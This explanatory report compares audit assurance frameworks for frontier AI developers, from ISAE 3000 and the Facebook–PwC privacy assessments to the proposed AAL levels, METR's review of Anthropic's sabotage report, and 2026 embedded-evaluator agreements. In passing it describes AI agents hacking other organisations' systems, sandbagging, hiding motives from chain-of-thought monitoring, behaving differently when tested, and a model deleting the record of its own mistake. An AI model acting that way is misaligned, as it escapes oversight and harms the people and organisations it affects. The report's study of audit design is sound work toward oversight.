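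Limited assurance, the lower level, also covers a wide range. ISAE 3000 requires it to be meaningful, which means raising readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". Anything from just above that point to just below reasonable assurance qualifies. Two developers could each publish a limited assurance report with almost the same closing sentence, even if one report was based on a few interviews and the other on weeks of inspection. The more harm a wrong conclusion could do, the more assurance readers need, and in some cases only reasonable assurance will be meaningful to them. A claim that a company has prevented a catastrophe is surely one of those cases.

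An auditor may also give separate conclusions, with different levels of assurance, on different parts of a subject. For example, it could give reasonable assurance that reviewers signed the 400 files, and limited assurance that the reviewers had the training that company policy requires.

### When the auditor cannot get the evidence

A scope limitation arises when the auditor can't obtain enough good evidence. Suppose the developer withholds 30 of the 400 files because they concern work for an intelligence agency, and the auditor can't check them another way. If the possible effects are material but confined to those files, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, saying that the statement is correct "except for" whatever the 30 files might have shown. If the gap could undermine the whole statement, the auditor disclaims, meaning that it gives no conclusion. It may also withdraw from the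 engagement if the law allows.

The auditor responds differently when it has the evidence and the evidence shows an error. If it found that reviewers had failed to sign 30 reviews, it would give a qualified conclusion if the error was confined, or an adverse conclusion if the error was so pervasive that the statement as a whole was wrong. If other evidence was missing, the auditor could not report only that gap and would have to describe the error too.

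These rules protect readers well when a client makes a broad claim and then obstructs the auditor, but much less when the client makes a narrow claim to begin with. If the developer's statement had covered only the 370 commercial releases, the 30 secret files would not have limited the auditor's evidence for it, and the auditor could have issued a clean conclusion.

### The Facebook privacy assessments

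The best-known example of this weakness comes from privacy. In 2011 Facebook settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The resulting order took effect in 2012 and required the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time, who expected auditors to make sure that Facebook and Google were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

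Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to examine a written assertion by Facebook's management. PwC's report on the two years to 11 February 2017 became public in 2018 (PwC, 2018). Management asserted that it had set up a comprehensive privacy programme "based on Company-specific criteria", and that its controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. In the previous period, the programme consisted of nine assertions with 61 supporting controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015) to the FTC.

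PwC tested the controls through inquiry, observation and inspection, and agreed with management. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), PwC concluded that the controls had operated effectively throughout the period, in all material respects, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC had therefore judged the controls against Facebook's own benchmarks.

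Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained information about Facebook users without their proper consent, in one of the largest misuses of Facebook's user data. EPIC, a privacy group that sued to obtain the assessments, reports on its *FOIA Cases* page that 87 million users were affected and that the data was collected from 2014 to 2016. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook learned of the matter in late 2015, well inside the period that PwC examined, and that it was not known whether anyone had told PwC.

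Why the assessment failed depends on whether PwC knew about the matter. If Facebook's management withheld the evidence, a stronger right of access might have helped. If PwC did know, either it judged the matter immaterial or the company's criteria allowed a favourable opinion anyway, and better access would not have changed the outcome.

Some gaps were visible to the FTC at the time. In 2015 and again in 2017, its staff wrote to Facebook to ask how far the assessment covered companies that Facebook had bought. Facebook replied that the order limited the assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc. PwC explained in 2015 that affiliates operating independently were outside the scope, though it tested Facebook's controls where they interacted with those affiliates. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reported that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, included a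 warning about the makers of phones and other devices. Facebook certified these firms before giving them access to user data, but it gave PwC little evidence that it had checked the information they provided. PwC still reached a favourable overall verdict, and it restricted the report to Facebook's management and the FTC, so users could not act on the warning.

Gray mainly criticises such assessments as circular, because management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies this based on that assertion. She cites a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Facebook and Google used customised checklists instead of the accountants' own detailed privacy principles. As far as Gray could tell from the redacted reports, the assessors didn't trace where users' data went, check whether users understood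 and consented to its use, or compare the companies' conduct with their executives' public promises. She adds that the FTC's privacy cases have usually concerned things a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, which an audit built on the company's own assertions will rarely find.

PwC did test the 61 controls and could have found out if staff had ignored them, so the charge of circularity, taken literally, goes too far. The weak point was the choice of those controls and criteria. Gray herself thinks a properly designed attestation with enough detail would look very much like an audit. She also points out that the professional standards already rule out criteria that omit factors relevant to the conclusion. The standards may therefore have been adequate and PwC may have applied them too generously, but the public can't tell, because the contracts are secret and much of each report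 is blacked out. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that such assessments let companies set the terms on which others evaluate them.

The FTC (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and rewrote the assessment rules. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management asserts. Facebook must give the assessor all relevant privacy information and must not mislead it. According to an FTC fact sheet, only the agency and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor. The programme now also covers services that share Facebook users' data, such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

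Under the new order, Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti. Protiviti stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and MLex reported that the firm based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses, and thought Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote for the company in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of its approach to privacy.

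The contrast with PwC's clean opinions suggests that outside criteria and independent testing make a difference. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Protiviti was assessing a new programme in its first six months, when gaps were likely. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had breached both the old order and the new one, for instance by continuing to share some users' information with apps even though it had told those users that the apps' access would expire.

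The AICPA has since changed the American rules, which partly addresses the complaint about assertions. In a new kind of examination, the practitioner measures the subject matter directly and the company does not have to supply a written assertion (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). This would have removed the circular wording from an engagement like PwC's, but Facebook could still have proposed the criteria.

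### What existing certificates cover at AI developers

AI developers already buy several kinds of outside assurance, most of it about information security and management rather than severe risks from models.

In a SOC 2 engagement, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The AICPA publishes the criteria, so a developer can't write its own as Facebook did. But the developer still describes the system the auditor will examine and selects the controls meant to satisfy the criteria. A good SOC 2 report on a developer's commercial service could reassure a bank that strangers can't read its data. It would not assess whether the model can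 help someone build a weapon, and it might not cover the separate systems where the developer trains its next model.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must satisfy a certification body that it has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing and treating AI risks. The company decides which activities its management system covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certified company can therefore follow its process correctly and still approve a dangerous model.

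A newer service adds technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. Specialists test the agents themselves and retest them every quarter. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, calls the offering promising but warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Quarterly testing is an improvement for a company that buys an AI agent to handle refunds, but it doesn't by itself extend the audit to a frontier developer's unreleased models.

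In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues found that frontier developers held SOC 2 reports and ISO security certificates and had commissioned tests of particular models. They saw little evidence of assurance about company-wide governance or about compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. External checks largely excluded models that companies used internally before release.

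They also sort the subjects of an audit by how quickly the results go out of date. Assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Assurance about logging, access controls and monitoring lasts longer, and assurance about who may approve or stop a release lasts longest. An auditor under ISAE 3000 has no duty to run further tests after the date of its report. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly opinion on one model's behaviour could easily cover a longer period than the model spends as the company's best.

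### Why criteria for severe AI risk are hard to make suitable

A developer that wanted a full audit of its protection against severe risks would almost immediately have to settle which criteria the audit should use. Suppose its safety framework allows it to release a model only if the model does not "significantly" help a novice make a biological weapon.

The auditor needs a benchmark relevant to that danger. One team might count correct answers to laboratory questions, while another might watch novices attempt harmless stand-in experiments with and without the model. As with customer satisfaction, the two measures could give different results for the same model. But a company can check a measure of customer satisfaction against later sales, while auditors have no long series of catastrophes against which to check a measure of catastrophic risk.

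Completeness is harder still, because the criteria have to include the dangers that matter, and some of those may be new. A framework that covers biology and cyberattacks, but not agents acting without permission inside the company, would omit the danger that METR investigated. Scores may also be unreliable, because they can depend on how skilfully the testers prompt the model and how much computing power they let it use. Two competent teams may therefore get different results, and a low score may mean only that the testers stopped too early.

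A developer that writes its own audit criteria has an interest in choosing ones it can meet. A law can set some of the criteria instead, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for audits of the largest online platforms. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US federal agency NTIA, recommended that audits, regardless of what the developer has claimed, apply substantive criteria developed with a broad range of interested parties. The agency acknowledged that much work remained to create such standards, including any specific to dangerous capabilities, and asked evaluators to show their work in the meantime so that others could evaluate them.

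An audit can still be worthwhile before anyone solves these problems, because ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to cover only the aspects of a subject that have suitable criteria. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer ran every test in its framework before each release, that it reported the results accurately to the people who decided on the release, and that only authorised staff could copy the model weights. The auditor could not conclude whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The report might then have to make clear that the opinion does not cover the models' overall safety.

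## Assurance levels proposed for audits of frontier AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how far readers can rely on an outside auditor's conclusions about a company. At each higher level, the auditor examines more of the company, gets deeper access and takes less on trust. The paper calls for audits that address, among other things, how dangerous a developer's work is.

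The proposal covers companies that build general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best and keep the weights private. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that emerge as people use the systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### The four levels

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
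|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, plus company practices | All company activities, unless there is a reason to exclude one | All activities, including the physical hardware |
| **Access** | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; a few interviews | A partial view of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; unredacted safety documents; interviews across departments | Model weights, training data, records of computing power, and any relevant staff or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips and unannounced visits |
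| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **What the auditor assumes** | The company's statements are largely true. | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled parts are typical. | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. | Nobody has a means of cheating that well-funded experts don't know about. |
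| **A possible conclusion** | "Three weeks of tests turned up no sign that this system is a dependable aid to new kinds of cyberattack." | "We reran some of the company's tests with the same results, and staff followed the release procedure for this model." | "The company carried out no hidden training run above the agreed size." | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat." |

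At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving. The auditor should notice if a basic safeguard fails, but may miss an ability that only very skilled prompting brings out, and will miss anything the company hides.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed most of its hacking tests. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. It would also check that the model it tested is the one the public uses by comparing their statistical signatures. The auditor can catch sloppy testing and cherry-picked results this way, but would probably not find a second model that the developer had trained in secret.

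An AAL-3 auditor could look for a secret model by checking how the developer used its computing power. If the data centres could have supplied 100 million chip-hours in a quarter and only 70 million appear in the logs, the auditor has to find out where the other 30 million went. At this level, the developer is not allowed to pay for its own audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. A certificate automatically becomes invalid when the developer makes a material change.

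AAL-4 borrows methods used to verify arms control treaties. Several independent teams would recheck what the others had examined, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and reward employees who reveal unrecorded computing. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level of certainty, for instance to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A leading developer might, for example, be one that produced a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best of its time. They don't settle which companies should move to higher levels, or when.

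The paper estimates that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year, though it calls these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are more research goals than services a developer can buy. The paper suggested they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively, but only with significant investment starting soon.

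### Why the levels cover the whole company

Brundage and colleagues justify the wide scope by pointing to four abstraction errors, in which people mistake one part of a company for the whole. For example, people might judge a developer safe because its public chatbot has passed every test an auditor could devise.

- **Portfolio blindness.** The developer also gives its researchers an internal model that can edit the company's code and launch experiments, and it sells a version with fewer guardrails to a cybersecurity firm. The auditor never saw either, so the favourable report on the chatbot is accurate but covers the least worrying of the three.
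- **Configuration drift.** The auditor tested the chatbot in March, when it could not search the web. In April the product team adds web search and loosens a filter that customers found annoying. Nobody has retrained the model, yet the system the auditor tested no longer exists.
- **Safe parts that combine unsafely.** The chatbot refuses to write a piece of malware. A criminal divides the job into harmless-looking pieces, requests each through a different account and assembles the answers. Researchers have demonstrated this tactic, and criminals have since used something like it. The error can also make a company look worse than it is, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a well-controlled system.
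- **Mismatched security boundaries.** The developer monitors its public service closely but lets hundreds of employees copy files from the servers that store the model weights. A thief needs only one employee's password. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Each kind of evidence helps the auditor interpret the others. If several employees describe a habit of cutting corners before a launch, the auditor has more reason to doubt the test reports from that period.

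AAL-1, by design, does not rule out most of these errors. The signature check at AAL-2 addresses some configuration drift, but portfolio blindness remains a serious problem until AAL-3, where the auditor may examine any system it chooses.

This is a convincing argument against drawing broad conclusions from narrow audits, but narrow audits can still be useful. A hospital that wants to know whether strangers can read its patients' messages has little need to know about the developer's whole research programme. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single components as long as the report explains how those components fit into the company.

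A wider scope also creates the problem of combining the evidence into a verdict. Brundage and colleagues call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument that would bring the different kinds of evidence together. Without an agreed method, two AAL-3 auditors could see everything in the same company and still disagree about how risky it is.

### How the levels differ from reasonable and limited assurance

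Accountants grade their confidence in a conclusion about a particular statement, however narrow. An auditor who opened the files for all 400 of a developer's release decisions might give reasonable assurance that a reviewer had signed each one. The same work would rank low on the AAL scale, or might not qualify at all, because it reveals little about the models or the rest of the company.

A developer could not reach AAL-3 by limiting what the auditor examines, because the auditor at that level may examine anything. Facebook, by contrast, excluded acquired companies' practices from PwC's assessment and still received a clean opinion. The AAL levels also make explicit how much honesty the auditor assumed, which matters more when a company has strong reasons to conceal a dangerous model than when it has minor paperwork lapses.

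A common scale might also make developers easier to compare. Buck classifies the AAL proposal as easy to use for comparisons and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as hard to use that way. He adds that comparability is useful for putting pressure on companies but can make them less willing to share private information, since candour could lower their ranking.

However, each level combines scope, access and resistance to deception, which don't always increase together. Suppose a security firm spends a year trying to steal a developer's weights, with full access to its network and without trusting its managers, but never examines what the models can do. An AAL-3 rating would greatly overstate the audit's scope, even though the work is too rigorous for AAL-1.

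The names can also be confusing. Accountants use "limited assurance" to mean a review under fixed standards, but Brundage and colleagues use it for AAL-1, where the audit team may spend its time trying to get a model to produce an exploit.

A reader could also mistake a high level for a good result. The level describes the auditor's confidence, so an AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable examples because they expect that companies will often be able to fix problems before the auditor publishes. That is a good reason to let companies respond, but the favourable examples make the confusion more likely.

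The level also doesn't show how the auditor handled missing evidence. An accountant would qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, so that companies gain nothing by hiding bad news. Buck illustrates a drawback with AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies. It at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind thought this made the scores less credible. An auditor who makes a best guess instead will be more accurate about secretive companies with good practices, but will give companies with bad practices a strong reason to stay silent.

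Auditors could avoid much of this by reporting scope, access and trust separately, alongside the assurance level. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to list the assumptions behind any claim about the whole company. Most readers would find that list more useful than the level number.

### Other ways to classify outside checks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal that Brundage also co-wrote, grades the parts of a review separately. It examines how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. It offers three review packages, which companies can mix.

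| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm with several kinds of specialist |
| **Evidence** | High-level documents, such as board minutes and organisation charts | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Day-to-day messages, system logs and technical tests as well |
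| **Benchmark** | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of specific controls |
| **Publication** | A notice that the review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected readers | A public summary, with details for selected readers |
| **Response to failures** | No delay to any release or training run | Delay until the company fixes a few key areas | Delay until the company fixes a broader set of key areas |
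| **Timing** | Whenever the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The controls turn a vague promise into something a reviewer can test. For example, if a framework promises that the argument for a model's safety will stay accurate after release, the company might appoint two people to monitor it and re-examine the possible threats every quarter. The reviewer can check whether the company did both. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review begins, much as Facebook's management did for PwC's review.

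The minimalist package is very weak. An accounting firm with little knowledge of frontier AI could read the board minutes, compare them with an ambiguous policy, and leave the company to announce that it had been reviewed. Homewood and colleagues concede that high-level documents give limited assurance of actual compliance, but think that this package or the next one up is realistic for a leading company's first review. They also give reasons for caution about access. During a review of cloud security, an insider found a weakness and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. A developer that opens its systems to reviewers takes a similar risk, though the reviewers may also find weaknesses it can repair.

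Separate choices about evidence, publication and timing give readers more information than a single level would, but they are harder to remember. A company could also combine an impressive reviewer with very limited evidence. Homewood and colleagues warn that some combinations make little sense, since AI specialists can add little if they see only organisation charts.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, classifies outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's work by rerunning its tests, examining its methods, or following its reasoning from evidence to conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses methods different from the developer's, which may include attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum's members use it more to design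 specialised tests or cope with busy periods than to evaluate safety claims.

These types help explain why two outside teams might both do good work yet give readers very different amounts of reassurance. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer improves its testing but does not necessarily check any of its claims. If the developer lists the biologist and an independent team of attackers together as "third-party assessors", readers can't tell the two contributions apart.

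However, the types don't indicate how rigorous an assessment is. A confirmation could involve rerunning every test or reading one document, and the Frontier Model Forum lets developers choose the depth. It suggests targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with robustness tests added as they get closer. This is sensible if the developer knows how close its model is, but the external assessor is there partly to determine that. The Forum's report doesn't cover broader audits or checks on compliance with regulations.

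The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and other organisations, takes a simpler approach. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Readers can use these conditions to dismiss an evaluation that clearly falls short, but not to tell one that barely meets them from one that goes well beyond them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

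Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level, so the review gives some idea of what that level means in practice.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means a misaligned AI system acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report focused mainly on Claude Opus 4 and considered nine ways the model could do damage, including planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote it as practice for obligations the company might later have under its safety framework.

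According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official work began on 20 August 2025, about ten weeks before publication on 28 October. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, a critique by its own staff, and other private material. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that METR knew of every feature that might make the model more capable.

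One question on the list was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If developers penalise a model for writing about deception, it may learn to leave such thoughts out while still acting on them, so its written reasoning would no longer be good evidence of its motives. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

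This is good evidence that even a limited review can help, because METR's persistent questioning led Anthropic to correct a mistake it had apparently made in good faith. But METR had to rely on Anthropic to find the mistake. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR might not have been able to tell it was wrong.

METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is only slightly reassuring. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. Those estimates mattered to the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable.

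METR agreed with the main conclusion but not with all the reasoning. It thought Anthropic was overconfident that the model could not conceal its motives, since the model might learn, without any elaborate plan, to avoid mentioning them. The model might also recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in the tests less informative. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, after Anthropic had changed its report and METR had added some new objections.

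The review fits AAL-1 well in how much it took on trust. METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many claims, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. The review fits AAL-1 less closely in other respects. AAL-1 auditors typically run their own tests on one system, whereas METR reported no new tests for this review and relied on documents, answers and its earlier measurements. But METR also considered use inside Anthropic, other AI developers and governments, and agreed that the conclusion would extend to some future models.

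METR stated directly that it agreed the risk was low. This is a stronger claim than accountants make in the cautious negative wording of limited assurance, and it concerns a much harder subject. METR could make it partly because it was giving its own judgement of an argument and didn't have to show that the evidence met a fixed standard. It also explained its doubts claim by claim, so a careful reader can see where the judgement is weakest.

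Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR considered the redactions in Anthropic's report reasonable, and said the only ones that mattered to its assessment were details about computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Readers therefore know which part of the argument they can't check.

METR (2026) has since reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public text and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of a broader Anthropic risk report. That section covers the danger that models might cause a catastrophe through automated research. All these reviews could probably be labelled AAL-1, although they examined different questions and used different evidence.

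### What readers might take from a level

If Anthropic had announced only that its sabotage report had "passed an AAL-1 audit", readers who knew the scale would understand that the auditor had taken much on trust. They would not learn that METR had interviewed one employee, that it disagreed with parts of the argument, or that the report did not try to cover help with biological weapons. Readers who didn't know the scale might learn only that an outsider had approved the report.

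Financial auditing gives little reason to expect that a formal grade will correct such misunderstandings. Its standard wording is decades old, but many people still believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is much more than auditors promise. Accountants call this the expectations gap. The AAL scale would be new to almost everyone, and its lowest level has the same name as something different.

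Researchers could test how readers interpret AAL numbers fairly cheaply before companies start printing them on their reports. They could give groups of insurers, business customers and members of the public the same account of an audit, adding an AAL number for one group, the accountants' wording for another, and a short list of what the auditor did not check for a third. They would then ask everyone whether the company could have hidden a model from the auditor, and whether the auditor had found the company safe. If the people who saw the number did worse on the second question than those who saw the list, the number would be misleading readers about what the auditor found.

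## Scope set by contract between developers and evaluators

AI developers and outside evaluators set the scope of the 2026 embedded assessments by private contract. No accepted standard specified what an engagement had to cover, so they negotiated which models the evaluators could see, which employees they could question and what they could publish. Outsiders seldom learn how such negotiations go, but this time they could at least compare the outcome with two chief executives' public promises.

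### The September pledges

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the progress of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to embed evaluators in the companies. He wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems, and OpenAI said within days that they should have "editorial independence".

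"Employee-like access" is ambiguous because employees' access depends on their role. Even if the phrase means a safety researcher's access, OpenAI's other statements that month suggested something narrower. Reuters reports that the company wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and wanted developers to be able to protect sensitive information. A safety researcher who notices something odd in one model's records can usually examine another model or ask the person who trained it, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope may have to negotiate first.

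Evaluators published a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, described the bargaining in a post that the AI newsletter thezvi quotes. In his last week at the company, he saw external auditors negotiating over small improvements to access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI dismissed him, but the agreements that the company later announced are consistent with his account.

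### METR's proposal for an alignment assessment

In July, METR argued that after a serious incident, outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The experts would establish what the agents did and which safeguards were active, examine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and try to trace the behaviour to its causes in training.

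On 14 October METR published a wider proposal for an alignment assessment, a study of whether a developer's AI agents act against human intentions and how bad the consequences could plausibly be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's description of ideal access as "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

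Suppose an evaluator reads a transcript in which a model under training deletes the record of its own mistake. The evaluator can report the deletion from the transcript alone, but with the training code and the simulated tasks, they could also rerun that part of the training with a different reward and see whether the model still learns to delete the record. A private interview might reveal that an engineer noticed the problem months earlier and that managers decided to continue.

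Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also argue that limited access, information and time can make external evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain. They point out that no common framework exists for describing types and levels of access. Two companies can therefore both promise "deep access" and mean different things.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its own programme the day after METR's proposal. It admitted six METR employees to the programme and described three tiers, with METR alone in the highest. The table compares METR's terms with those of SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier. A dash marks a term missing from the accounts by NDTV, Clubic and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

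| | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| **Duration** | — | — |
| **Access** | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | More limited |
| **Outside the scope** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | — |
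| **Who picks the tests** | METR | — |
| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | — |
| **Publication** | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| **Payment** | METR accepts none | — |

METR's terms come close to what it had asked for, and they grew out of a smaller engagement. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article hostile to both Anthropic and METR, reports that in September Anthropic had invited METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems.

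Model architecture, the design of a model's network, is probably the most important exclusion. An evaluator might need architectural details to judge, for example, whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share these details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason.

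Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. It is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. The two had not settled the details of Faculty's access and reporting by early October.

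Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and to have no financial or operational dependence on it. METR does well by that test. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for this work, although developers provide access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, which makes fees easier to refuse. Faculty does not look financially independent of Anthropic, because its parent company, Accenture, shares a large project with the developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards.

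### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them examines reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. The terms below come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length. A dash marks a term missing from the accounts by thezvi, ITPro and Mother Jones.

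| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| **Duration** | Four months | — | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | — |
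| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), related data, records of interventions, monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, documents behind OpenAI's safety case | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Who picks the tests** | Apollo, within four agreed claims | METR, within the selected run | Transluce, within the agreed subject | —, though the work uses Goodfire's own platform |
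| **Contact with staff** | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | — | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | — |
| **Publication** | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Findings, with redactions of confidential information | The same, but nothing about models in internal use only | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| **Payment** | — | METR accepts none | — | — |

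OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, which OpenAI said envisioned "a broad survey of misalignment". METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and can follow up on what it finds, but it cannot decide that a different run deserves more attention. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

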